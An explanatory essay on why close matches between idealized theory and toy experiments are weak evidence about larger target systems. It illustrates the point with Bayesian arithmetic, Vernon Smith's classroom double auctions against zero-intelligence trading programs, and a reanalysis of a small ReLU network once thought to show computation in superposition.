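# When close agreement between idealized theory and toy experiments is weak evidence

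## What a match between theory and toy experiment can show

Scientists often try a new theory on a small system they built themselves before they rely on it for a large one. Economists have run markets among student volunteers, and machine-learning researchers train networks small enough to take apart. Small systems take few resources, and researchers can inspect every part of them. Agreement is also easier to get, because the designers of an experiment can arrange for the theory's assumptions to hold. When they do, predictions and measurements often match almost perfectly, and a plot with every measured point on the predicted curve is hard to dispute. Philosophers of science have long asked what such a plot is evidence for. The question now has practical importance in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, because researchers in that field study small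 models in the hope of learning about large ones.

The *target system* is the thing researchers want to learn about, such as a large language model, a real market or an astrophysical black hole. An *idealized theory* is one whose predictions follow from simplifying assumptions that are false, or that nobody has checked, in the target system. A *toy experiment* is a small experiment built so that most or all of those assumptions hold.

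Take a made-up case. A theorist wants to know how fast a neural network's error falls during training. Full-sized networks are too messy for an exact calculation, so the theorist assumes random inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, a single hidden layer, an endless supply of data and training steps of vanishing size, and derives a formula for the error at every moment. A colleague then trains a network with one hidden layer on plenty of bell-shaped random inputs, in very small steps. The measured error follows the formula to within one percent. (Matches like this do occur, for instance in deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear step between layers and whose learning curves theorists can sometimes derive exactly.)

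The colleague's plot might support any of three claims. The weakest is that the algebra is correct and the code does what its author intended. The stronger *toy claim* is that the theory correctly describes how the toy system behaves and why. The theory could match the plot and still be wrong about why, because a different mechanism, a *rival explanation*, might predict the same curve. The *transfer claim* is that the same mechanism operates in the target system, with the same quantitative consequences. These claims are easy to tell apart when stated side by side, but they can be confused in practice because the same plot can illustrate all three.

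### Solving the equations right, and solving the right equations

Engineers who simulate aircraft and reactors have long separated some of these questions into *verification* and *validation*. Roache (1998), borrowing from Boehm and Blottner, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2007) gives the fuller definitions that the American societies of aeronautical and mechanical engineers adopted. Verification determines whether an implementation accurately represents the developer's description of the model and the model's solution, so a code can pass every verification test even if its equations describe no real system. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses.

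Engineers use the method of manufactured solutions to verify code that solves differential equations. They pick a function, alter the differential equation so that this function solves it, run the code on the altered equation and measure how far the output lies from the function they picked. Oberkampf and Trucano rank manufactured solutions above every other kind of benchmark for accuracy, and they note that such solutions correspond to no physically meaningful phenomenon. A close match is therefore evidence that the code solves the equation accurately, but it provides no evidence about how air or water behaves.

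Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) went further in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They were writing about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which US agencies were then using to assess a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, and they thought the terms "verification" and "validation" overstated what could be shown about such models. They argued that a proposition can be proved true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every component is independently known to be correct. An aquifer is not a closed system in this sense, because nobody has complete data on how easily water moves through it. They give the example of an author who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home working cannot conclude that it is raining, because the author may have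 stayed in on a sunny day. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction succeeded is the same mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent.

Oreskes and colleagues complained about the habit of checking a computer's numerical solution against an exact solution on paper. A mismatch is reason to worry about the code, but a match "entails nothing about the correspondence of either one to material reality". They proposed calling the exercise bench-marking so that nobody would take it for more.

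A small neural network fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is both a program carrying out a calculation and an example of what the theory describes. If the theory is a theorem and the network satisfies every premise exactly, the system is closed in the sense of Oreskes and colleagues. Only an algebraic mistake or a bug could then cause a mismatch, so the match is verification even though it looks like an experiment. Most toy experiments don't quite satisfy the premises. The network in the made-up case saw a finite amount of data and took steps of finite size, and the match shows that the formula remains accurate despite those departures. This result is sometimes useful, but it applies only to the toy network.

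According to Oberkampf and Trucano, validation includes comparing the model with experiments, extrapolating it to the application, and deciding whether the estimated accuracy of the extrapolation is good enough. A toy experiment helps with the comparison, but extrapolation needs a further argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) points out that laboratory scientists, like those who run simulations, often manipulate one thing to learn about another, and that both need "an argument of some substance" to show that what they learn from the first applies to the second.

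Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which researchers compared a groundwater model's forecast with later events. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. In several cases, the modellers had tuned the model on too short a run of data to capture the range of conditions possible at the site. The parallel is imperfect, since a tuned model has adjustable numbers and the theory in the made-up case has none. But later conditions that were missing from the earlier data, a common cause of failure, can also make a theory without adjustable numbers fail. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, similarly concluded that engineers can carry out verification with a high degree of confidence, but that validation is the bottleneck.

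Confirming observations still have value. Oreskes and colleagues held that the more numerous and varied such observations are, the more probable it is that the model is free of flaws. Some arithmetic helps show how much a single match should change anyone's confidence in the model.

### A worked example

The *Bayes factor* of a result is how many times more probable the result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this factor gives the updated odds. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. They assume that the match bears on the transfer claim only through the toy claim, so once a researcher knows whether the theory is right about the toy, the plot gives no further evidence about the target.

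Suppose the researcher initially gives the toy claim a probability of 0.5. If the toy claim is true, the researcher gives the transfer claim a probability of 0.30, because the target breaks many of the theory's assumptions. If the toy claim is false, the researcher gives the transfer claim 0.05, since the mechanism might operate in the target even though something else produces the toy result. The overall probability of the transfer claim is the average of the two, 0.175.

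The plot shows a match that is 19 times as probable if the toy claim is true as if it is false. Even odds on the toy claim become 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. The probability of the transfer claim becomes 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.29.

| Stage | Toy claim | Transfer claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before the match | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| After a match with Bayes factor 19 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| If the toy claim were certain | 1.00 | 0.30 |
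| After the match and a successful test on the target | 0.97 | 0.71 |

No match, however exact, can raise the probability of the transfer claim above 0.30. Ten further decimal places of agreement would add little more than one percentage point. The match gives a Bayes factor of 19 in favour of the toy claim, but only about 1.9 in favour of the transfer claim. Even an infinite Bayes factor for the toy claim would give only about 2 for the transfer claim.

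Starting the toy claim at even odds also overstates how much a match can show. When the theory is a carefully checked theorem and the experiment satisfies its premises, the toy claim may already have a probability of 0.99 before anyone trains a network. The same match then raises the probability of the transfer claim by about 0.002.

A mismatch would have been more informative about transfer than the match was. Suppose the match has probability 0.95 if the toy claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, which gives the Bayes factor of 19. A mismatch would then lower the probability of the toy claim to 0.05 and that of the transfer claim to about 0.06. This would cut the odds on transfer by a factor of three, whereas the match slightly less than doubled them. So there is good reason to run the toy experiment early, since it can rule out a bad theory with little effort, even if success is only weak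 evidence of transfer.

An *independent test* gives the transfer claim stronger support than the match does. Its outcome does not follow from the assumptions behind the theory and the toy experiment, and the theory could fail it. Suppose the researcher derives a prediction about the target itself, and the predicted result has a probability of 0.6 if the transfer claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The Bayes factor is 6, less than a third of the one for the match, but a success raises the probability of the transfer claim from 0.29 to about 0.71. Without the toy experiment, the same success would have raised it from 0.175 to 0.56.

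The ceiling of 0.30 is the researcher's estimate of the probability that a mechanism at work in the toy is also at work in the target. If that estimate were 0.90, the same match would raise the probability of the transfer claim from about 0.48 to 0.86, and toy evidence would be very good evidence. Much of the disagreement over toy experiments is, or ought to be, about this estimate, and the closeness of the match does not help settle it. The assumption behind the arithmetic can also fail. If toy and target share a feature that governs the behaviour of both, a result in the toy can bear on the target by another route. A Bayesian theorem about laboratory analogues of black holes depends on such a link.

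### Good fits and severe tests

Roberts and Pashler (2000) raised a closely related problem in psychology. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, they objected to crediting a quantitative theory because it fits the data closely. They argued that a good fit leaves out three facts readers need. The first is what the theory could not have fitted, because a theory flexible enough to fit any curve gets no support from fitting this one. The second is how variable the data are, because noisy data do not exclude even the outcomes that the theory rules out. The third is how likely other outcomes were, because the theory may have been able to fit every plausible result. They added that they could find no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. They recommended working out which outcomes the theory rules out, then checking whether the data clearly exclude those outcomes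 and whether plausible alternative results would have contradicted the theory.

Their target was theories with free parameters, numbers that the researcher adjusts until the curve fits. The formula in the made-up case has none. It predicts a single curve before the experiment starts, so the objection about flexibility doesn't apply. Such a specific prediction deserves some credit. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) retells an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl that shows why. One forecaster predicts three days of rain in Turin next month, and another predicts rain on the third, the fourth and the seventh. A 30-day month has about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. Of these, 4,060 fit the first forecast and only one fits the second.

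When a theory with no adjustable parameters matches a toy experiment, flexibility can't explain the match. But the match is still weak evidence, because the designer set up the experiment in a way that allowed almost no other result. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, summed up what a test needs in the requirement that the theory might plausibly have failed it. The lack of adjustable parameters also doesn't make the toy any more like the target system.

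More careful measurement does not narrow it either. Meehl argued in 1967 that better experiments make the test harder for a theory that predicts a definite number, as theories in physics tend to, and easier for one that predicts only that some difference exists. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .*, says he missed this on several readings, although Meehl italicized it in the first paragraph. Toy theories that predict whole curves are like the theories in physics, so measuring the toy more precisely is a harder test of the toy claim, but it does not change the 0.30.

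In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2018) builds a general account of evidence around this kind of worry. Her minimal requirement is that agreement between data and a claim counts for little if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement and had little capacity to find flaws in the claim. She calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". Her fuller *severity requirement*, which she restates in *Severe Testing* (2025), has two parts. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the hypothesis would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false.

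Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins of Duke University published a model that purported to predict which chemotherapy would help which cancer patient, and more than 100 patients signed up for trials based on it. A student complained that the developers had discarded over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another centre applied the same methods but kept the test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance. Toy experiments involve no such misconduct, because their designers disclose what they have left out. But in both cases, before the comparison began, someone removed the cases where the model might have failed.

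The severity requirement gives a different answer for each claim. The match in the made-up case is a severe test of the algebra and the code, because most slips would have moved the curve. It is a severe test of the toy claim only if rival explanations predict a different curve. It is a poor test of the transfer claim, because the theory can be right about the toy and wrong about everything else. With the numbers above, a match as good as the observed one would turn up about 43 percent of the time even if the transfer claim were false.

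Mayo rejects Bayes factors as a measure of how well a claim has been tested, and one of her objections applies directly to toy experiments. A Bayes factor may compare a hypothesis with only one competitor when many others are possible. If the hypothesis is that 90 percent of swans are white and the competitor is that all swans are black, one white swan refutes the competitor and makes the Bayes factor infinite, but it does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that 30 or 60 percent of swans are white. Van Dongen and colleagues reply that severity makes sense only relative to alternatives, and that researchers should test a claim against its most plausible rivals. They also fault Mayo for leaving out the precision of a prediction, which they consider much of what makes a test severe.

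The two camps differ less here than they seem to, since both give the researcher reason to look for rival explanations. In the worked example, the Bayes factor of 19 depended on a probability of only 0.05 that the match would occur if the toy claim were false. That probability averages over every way the toy claim could be false. Suppose that half of the probability on "false" belongs to a rival mechanism that predicts the same curve. The plot would look the same, but the chance of a match under "false" would rise from 0.05 to 0.5, the Bayes factor would fall from 19 to 1.9, and the toy claim would end with a probability of about 0.66 instead of 0.95.

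### When a match is strong evidence

A close match can still teach a lot, most clearly when the derivation was in doubt. Some derivations run to dozens of pages, and others rely on steps that no mathematician has justified. A researcher who therefore gives the toy claim a probability of 0.5, rather than 0.99, can become much more confident after seeing the points fall on the predicted curve, because few algebraic errors would leave that curve unchanged. However, Oberkampf and Trucano warn that programming errors and numerical inaccuracies can cancel one another and give an illusion of accuracy, so they want verification finished before anyone compares a model with experiments.

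Uncontrolled approximations are a related case. An approximation is uncontrolled when nobody has a bound on the error it introduces. For example, a theorist may drop a term in the hope that it is small, or treat two dependent quantities as independent. Oberkampf and Trucano describe algorithms that are derived for smooth solutions but that engineers apply to problems with hardly any smoothness. Nobody can tell whether these algorithms give correct answers without running the code on specific problems. A match is informative here because the assumptions are false even in the toy experiment, so they don't guarantee the outcome and the theory could have failed. But the match only covers the settings the researcher tried. To learn how far the approximation holds beyond them, someone has to vary the settings and look for the point where it fails.

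A match is also good evidence when rival explanations predicted a different number. Van Dongen and colleagues cite the solar eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington tested Einstein's theory of gravity against Newton's. The two theories gave precise, incompatible values for how much the sun bends passing starlight, so a measurement that favoured one would count against the other. Designers of toy experiments can set up a similar test by working out what the best rival explanation predicts and choosing settings where the two predictions differ. However, Eddington measured starlight passing the actual sun, while a result from a toy experiment still has to be shown to apply to the system the toy represents.

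## Laboratory markets that matched supply-and-demand theory

In 1962, laboratory economics produced one of its best-known matches between theory and experiment, in a test of supply and demand. A strong rival explanation for the match emerged about thirty years later, largely by accident. In the textbook derivation, every buyer and seller takes the market price as given and trades whatever amount brings the most profit. The *competitive equilibrium* is the price at which the amount on offer equals the amount buyers want. The derivation doesn't explain how a market finds that price. Textbooks often fill the gap with the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras's idea of a fictional auctioneer, who calls out one price after another and lets nobody trade until supply equals demand.

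Most experiments of this kind use a *double auction* instead. Buyers call out bids and sellers call out offers for everyone to hear, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid meets or exceeds an offer. The experimenter assigns each buyer a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. In a trade, the buyer gains the value minus the price, and the seller gains the price minus the cost. The experimenter can calculate the equilibrium from these values and costs, but the traders don't calculate it.

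Suppose that four buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6 and 4, that four sellers have costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and that each person can trade one unit. At any price between 6 and 7, only the buyers with values of 10 and 8 want to buy, and only the sellers with costs of 3 and 5 want to sell, so the theory predicts two trades in that price range. The traders' total gain is 10 + 8 − 3 − 5 = 10, and no other set of trades gives more. The experimenter knows the predicted trades and the maximum gain before anyone makes a bid.

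### Smith's classroom markets

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reported ten markets of this type, most with undergraduates and roughly twenty to forty traders. Each student received a card with a private value or cost. Any buyer or seller could raise a hand and shout a price, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The pair then dropped out until the next trading period, when everyone started again with the same card. A period lasted five to ten minutes.

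The first market went as follows. Scatter is the standard deviation of prices around the predicted price, as a percentage of that price.

| Period | Trades (theory: 6) | Average price (theory: $2.00) | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |

The cards would have allowed prices from $0.75 to $3.25. In eight of the ten markets, Smith found that prices tended strongly to approach the prediction. A graduate class in economic theory came closest. In its fourth period the average price was $3.12, against a prediction of $3.125, and the scatter was 0.6 percent. Smith then handed out new buyers' cards, which raised the predicted price to $3.45. Prices overshot to an average of $3.68, then fell to $3.52 in the next period.

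The cards did not guarantee these results. Smith pointed out that in the first market each buyer could have traded with a seller who had the same limit, in which case everyone would have traded and prices would have ranged over the whole $2.50. The theory had also done poorly in an earlier experiment, in 1948, when Edward Chamberlin let participants walk around and haggle in pairs. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, describes Chamberlin's prices as volatile and says that the traders obtained only a fraction of the possible gains. Smith's markets also had few traders and no auctioneer, so they did not meet some of the theory's usual assumptions. The price prediction could have failed, so its success is real evidence for the theory.

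Two markets did not fit the theory. In one, every seller had a cost of $3.10, so the theory predicted that price, but trading settled about 20 cents above it. In the other, only sellers could call out prices. Prices stayed below equilibrium after the first period, and their scatter grew from 2.9 to 7 percent. Smith concluded that the shapes of the supply and demand curves and the rules of trading might matter, as well as the point where the curves cross.

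The experiments were much weaker evidence about why prices converged. Smith could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium only through some kind of learning, so he repeated the trading periods to let traders learn. He also compared several formulas for how fast prices adjust, but these described the market as a whole and could not show how individual traders reasoned.

### Programs that bid at random

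Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes how the rival explanation arose. Many reports blamed computerized trading for the 1987 stock market crash. Sunder doubted them and started a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. His students wrote programs that traded with one another, and they wanted him to enter one too. He and a colleague, Dhananjay Gode, wrote a strategy in one line of code. A seller's program asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer's program bid a random amount between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and did not learn. The only restriction was that they could not trade at a loss.

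Prices in a market of twelve such programs still moved towards the equilibrium. More surprisingly, the programs and people both reached around 99 percent *allocative efficiency*, which is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible gain. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for one, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

Gode and Sunder published the comparison in 1993 and called the programs zero-intelligence traders. Ladley reviews the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012). Gode and Sunder ran markets of twelve traders under five different pairs of supply and demand curves. The traders were graduate business students in some markets, random programs barred from trading at a loss in others, and random programs without that constraint in others. The unconstrained programs could bid any whole number from 1 to 200,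 whatever the good was worth to them. Markets of students and of constrained programs were close to 99 percent efficient. Markets of unconstrained programs stayed below about 90 percent, and their prices did not converge.

Gode and Sunder had written the constrained programs, so they knew that the programs did not maximize profit. An efficiency of 99 percent was therefore about as probable under random bidding as under the reasoning the textbook assumes, and the Bayes factor between those two explanations was close to 1. The human traders may well have reasoned carefully, but nobody could infer this from their efficiency, because the auction would have produced nearly the same figure without any reasoning.

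In 1962, Gary Becker had already shown that consumers who choose at random from what they can afford will still, as a group, buy less of a good when its price rises. Becker kept the fictional auctioneer, while Gode and Sunder put random choice into Smith's auction.

### Why disorderly trading scores so well

The four-buyer market shows how random trading can come so close to the maximum. Suppose the buyer with a value of 6 trades first, with the seller whose cost is 3. Then the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 7, and the buyer at 8 with the seller at 5. That makes three trades instead of the two the theory predicts, and the prices could be 4, 9 and 6. But each trade yields a gain of 3, so the total is 9, or 90 percent of the maximum.

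Who trades with whom does not affect the total, which is the sum of the values of everyone who bought minus the costs of everyone who sold. The two buyers and two sellers who should have traded all did. The only waste came from an extra buyer with a value of 6 and an extra seller with a cost of 7, who together reduced the total by 1. People who trade when they would not in equilibrium tend to be near the margin, because those far from it can rarely find a partner without taking a loss.

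The rule against losses still does not guarantee a good result. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, 8 with 7, 6 with 5 and 4 with 3, nobody loses, but the total gain is only 4. If each trade is picked at random from the profitable pairs that remain, with every pair equally likely, efficiency averages 73 percent across all possible sequences. Random bids raise the average to 93 percent. In that version, a computer repeatedly picks one remaining buyer and one remaining seller, draws a bid between zero and the buyer's value and an offer between the seller's cost and 13, and completes the trade if the bid is at least as high as the offer. A buyer with a value of 10 can bid higher than a buyer with a value of 4, so the people with most to gain tend to trade first, even though the bids are random.

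Gode and Sunder later derived results of this kind mathematically, and one of them can be reconstructed briefly. Suppose a single unit costs its seller nothing, one buyer values it at 1, and an unlimited number of other buyers value it at some smaller amount *b*. Each buyer bids a random amount between 0 and their own value, and the highest bidder gets the unit. With unlimited other buyers, one of them will bid almost exactly *b*. The first buyer's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the first buyer is outbid with probability *b*, and the market then loses 1 − *b*. The expected loss is therefore *b*(1 − *b*), which is never more than a quarter. A higher *b* makes it more likely that the wrong buyer gets the unit, but reduces the loss when that happens. Since the largest possible gain is 1, average efficiency is at least 75 percent. According to Sunder, letting sellers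 make offers as well raises this lower bound to 81 percent. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, used such calculations to explain high efficiency by a market's observable rules and the shape of its supply and demand curves.

Prices can seem to converge for a similar reason. *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) attributes this to the order in which people tend to trade. If the buyer willing to pay 10 trades first with the seller willing to accept 3, the price can be anywhere between 3 and 10. If the buyer at 8 then trades with the seller at 5, the price can only be between 5 and 8, and no profitable pairs remain. The possible range narrows toward the equilibrium during the period, without any trader having to learn anything, and widens again when a new period starts. When Brewer and colleagues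 simulated 1,000 periods with random programs, the variance of the final prices was 152, compared with 531 for all prices.

### Changing the curves separates the explanations

If the programs succeed because of the auction's rules and the supply and demand curves, they should fail with other curves. When Gode and Sunder first presented their results, at a conference in Arizona, someone suggested that their choice of curves was responsible, and they went back to run more simulations.

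In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that the average price among programs trading at random can differ substantially from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that probability theory predicts the size of the difference in advance. Cliff explained why in a later lecture, *Market-Based Systems* (2008). Random bids and offers produce a spread of transaction prices, and the average is close to the equilibrium price if the spread is symmetric about that price, but not if it is lopsided.

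In an extreme case, the four buyers stay the same but every seller has a cost of 5. Four sellers compete for the three buyers who value the good at more than 5, so the equilibrium price is 5. Random programs cannot sell below 5 and will often sell above it, so their average price must be above equilibrium. Their efficiency is still 100 percent, because all three of those buyers get a unit and it doesn't matter which seller supplies it. A researcher who measured only efficiency would see no difference between these programs and ideal traders.

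Smith had already run almost the same market with people, in the experiment where every seller had a cost of $3.10 and prices settled 20 cents too high. The students traded for imaginary profits, and a seller who sold at cost gained nothing. Smith later repeated the design with cash, paying traders their profits plus about five cents for each trade. By the third period, every trade took place at exactly $3.10, which random programs would essentially never achieve. This result, reported in a footnote, was evidence against random bidding about thirty years before anyone proposed it as an explanation, though it came from a single repeat of one market.

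Cliff and Bruten concluded that the 1993 results were artefacts of the experimental set-up, and they proposed a slightly more capable program called ZIP ("zero-intelligence-plus"). A ZIP seller sets its price at its cost plus a margin. It raises the margin after a trade above that price and lowers it when trades or competing offers come in below. Buyers do the reverse. This is a small amount of learning, far short of the textbook's profit maximization, but groups of ZIP traders came significantly closer to the human data than the random programs did.

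Brewer and colleagues separated the explanations in another way, by removing the process that shrinks the range of possible prices without changing the curves. As soon as a trade used up a value or a cost, the experimenters passed it on to another participant, so the market never ran out of profitable trades. Nothing then made the random programs' prices converge, and they did not converge over about 1.5 million simulated trades. In the first set-up, the equilibrium price was 55 to 60, but the programs' prices averaged 78, with a variance that stayed near 675. Among sixteen undergraduates in the same set-up, the average price fell from 81 in the first hundred trades to 63 in the last 93, and the variance fell from 85.5 to 6.5.

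Prices among human traders did not quite reach 55 to 60, and in another market with the same predicted range they settled near 76. Brewer and colleagues found a better fit when they weighted each value and cost by how often it had come up for trade. But they could calculate those weights only after the experiment, so the better fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The evidence that prices converge with human traders but not with random programs is much stronger.

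### What survives of the original finding

Gode and Sunder had made claims about both prices and efficiency, and the claim about prices has fared badly. Gjerstad and Shachat, who reviewed the debate more than twenty-five years later, compared the spread of prices within trading periods. The median standard deviation was 8.53 for constrained random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a simple model in which traders learn from recent bids and offers. Prices seem to settle and remain stable only when traders learn.

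Gjerstad and Shachat also disputed the credit that Gode and Sunder gave the market for the high efficiency. Gode and Sunder had treated the rule against losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A real exchange can stop buyers from spending money they do not have, but it cannot stop them from paying more than a good is worth to them, because the people running it do not know that value. Traders must therefore avoid losses themselves, and the unconstrained programs, which traded in the same auction without the rule, were much less efficient. This objection seems right, and it means that the auction's rules alone did not produce the 99 percent efficiency. It does not restore the textbook explanation, though, because refusing a loss is very different from seeking the largest profit.

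The result also depended on a condition that went unnoticed for longer. In the original auction, every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, and the programs then drew new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that without these new draws, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient, and learning, which slightly lowers efficiency in the original version, raises it sharply. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* likewise replicates the 1993 results and traces them to a subtle assumption about the market's procedure. Intelligence could contribute little in Gode and Sunder's auction, so its small contribution there is poor evidence about auctions with other procedures.

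Within those limits, the finding about efficiency holds up, and it has passed at least one test on a different question. In equilibrium theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, because nobody needs to trade above it. In laboratory markets such ceilings do have effects, which economists had attributed to people changing their strategies. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that random programs reproduce many of these effects, five out of seven by Ladley's count. The programs have no strategies to change, so the standard explanation was unnecessary for those five. But when experimenters introduced a ceiling after prices among human traders had settled, it made no difference, presumably because the traders had learned what to expect, which programs without memory cannot do.

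Sunder later made a more modest claim than the 1993 paper's language suggests, that a "weak pursuit of self-interest may be sufficient" for efficient allocation. Whether even this holds outside the laboratory is a separate question, and the designers of government spectrum auctions later faced a version of it. Researchers still often use random programs in place of real traders in simulated markets. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman tested whether traders in such a market could gain by trading differently. They found more profitable strategies using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Each trader can therefore have a reason to stop trading at random even when the market as a whole is efficient.

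## A small network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons

A simpler explanation also replaced the popular interpretation of a toy experiment in machine learning, and one of the people who built the experiment helped find it. The experiment concerns *computation in superposition*, the hypothesis that a neural network can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. This extends the idea of *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

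A *ReLU* neuron adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This cut-off at zero is the only nonlinear step in the small networks discussed here, so a network with 50 neurons would seem able to compute only about 50 separate nonlinear functions. It might compute more if its inputs are *sparse*, meaning nearly all of them are zero at any one time. Several functions could then share a neuron because they would rarely use it at the same time. If large models work this way, researchers can't understand them by studying what each neuron does.

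In theory, a network can compute more functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues that detects every pair of active inputs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and fires only if at least two of them are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair shows whether that pair is on. The number of neurons needed grows far more slowly than the number of inputs, but the proof is useful only at enormous sizes. With a million inputs, one factor in the bound is about 25 billion. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, and *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) noted that there had been little research on whether networks can learn such circuits in practice.

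### The compressed-computation model

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that looked like the missing example. They built it to test attribution-based parameter decomposition, their method for splitting a network's weights into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any given input. The network has one layer of 50 neurons. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and should output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each number *x*. A *residual connection* adds the input directly to the output, so the neurons only have to supply the 100 ReLUs.

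The naive strategy is to give 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignore the other 50. Training minimized the squared error. For an ignored function, this error is zero when the input is negative, because the ReLU is zero there. When the input is positive, the error is *x*², which averages 1/3. An ignored function therefore has an average loss of 1/6, and the average over all 100 functions is half of that, or 0.0833. The trained network reached about 0.06, and it spread its weights over all 100 functions instead of favouring 50. Only a network that shared its neurons among functions seemed able to do this.

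Braun and colleagues were more cautious and called the phenomenon *compressed computation*. Computation in superposition should depend heavily on how sparse the inputs are, and they suspected that their network's solution did not. They could not settle the question because the experiments "transpired to be more complicated than they initially appeared".

The 100 inputs reached the neurons through a fixed random matrix, which later turned out to be crucial. The matrix assigned each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and its transpose turned the result back into 100 numbers. Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the naive strategy at that width. They attributed the network's worse performance in narrower spaces to interference between the inputs.

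### Tracing the advantage to noise

Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the original paper, supervised the reanalysis. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. A forum post with the same title appeared on 23 June 2025.

They began with algebra. A hundred random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly, so reading one input back also picks up traces of the other 99. The residual connection therefore delivers a slightly garbled copy of *x*, and the neurons have to correct the garbling as well as supply the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the whole network is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons trained to produce

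*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*,

where the *mixing matrix* *M* contains the corrections. In effect, the architecture had added noise to the labels, and the noise in each label depended on the other inputs.

Having to correct the garbling can lower the loss. Without mixing, one neuron that has to serve two functions can compute one perfectly and ignore the other, for an average loss of 0.0833. If each label also includes a third of the other input, the correct outputs are 1 and 1/3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. A neuron that responds equally to both inputs and writes 2/3 to both outputs is off by 1/3 on each. When the first input is −1 and the second is still 0, the neuron writes 0 to both, which is right for the first output and off by 1/3 for the second. Averaged over all input values, the loss is 0.0556.

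The mixing has made the two labels more alike, so one neuron can come closer to both without computing two ReLUs. Scored against plain ReLUs, the same neuron would have a loss of 0.0926, worse than the naive strategy. If each label includes two thirds of the other input, the best such neuron's loss goes back to 0.0833, because it can't produce the negative outputs needed to match the labels.

Bhagat and colleagues then removed the mixing from the real model by setting *M* to zero. If neuron sharing had produced the advantage, the network should still have beaten 0.0833, but it did not do so on sparse inputs.

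The noise might only have helped training find a good solution that would also work without noise. To check, they trained a network with mixing, then continued training it on clean labels. Its loss quickly returned to the naive level.

They also varied the strength of the mixing, using random matrices whose entries had standard deviations from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as the standard deviation increased to about 0.03 and then rose again, as in the two-function example. Random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.032. Braun and colleagues had chosen a width at which the network beat the naive strategy, without knowing that this width also gave close to the most helpful amount of noise. A much wider space would have reduced the interference that they blamed for poor performance and, if Bhagat and colleagues are right, removed the advantage too.

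The weights fit this explanation. A layer of 50 neurons can carry at most 50 independent directions. To exploit the mixing, it should keep the 50 that the matrix *I* + *M* stretches most, called its top singular vectors, where *I* is the matrix that leaves every input unchanged. The trained network preserved roughly the top 50 and strongly weakened the rest, with a sharp drop around the fiftieth.

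Finally, Bhagat and colleagues built a network from the mixing matrix *M* alone, without training it. They used semi-non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a matrix as the product of two others, one of which has no negative entries. The non-negative factor became the input weights, since the trained network's input weights were mostly non-negative. The resulting network beat the naive loss over a range of mixing strengths, and its loss fell and rose much as the trained network's did. But its loss never got as low, and its weights were less sparse. *M* is therefore enough to produce some of the advantage, but nobody has fully worked out how the trained network obtains the rest.

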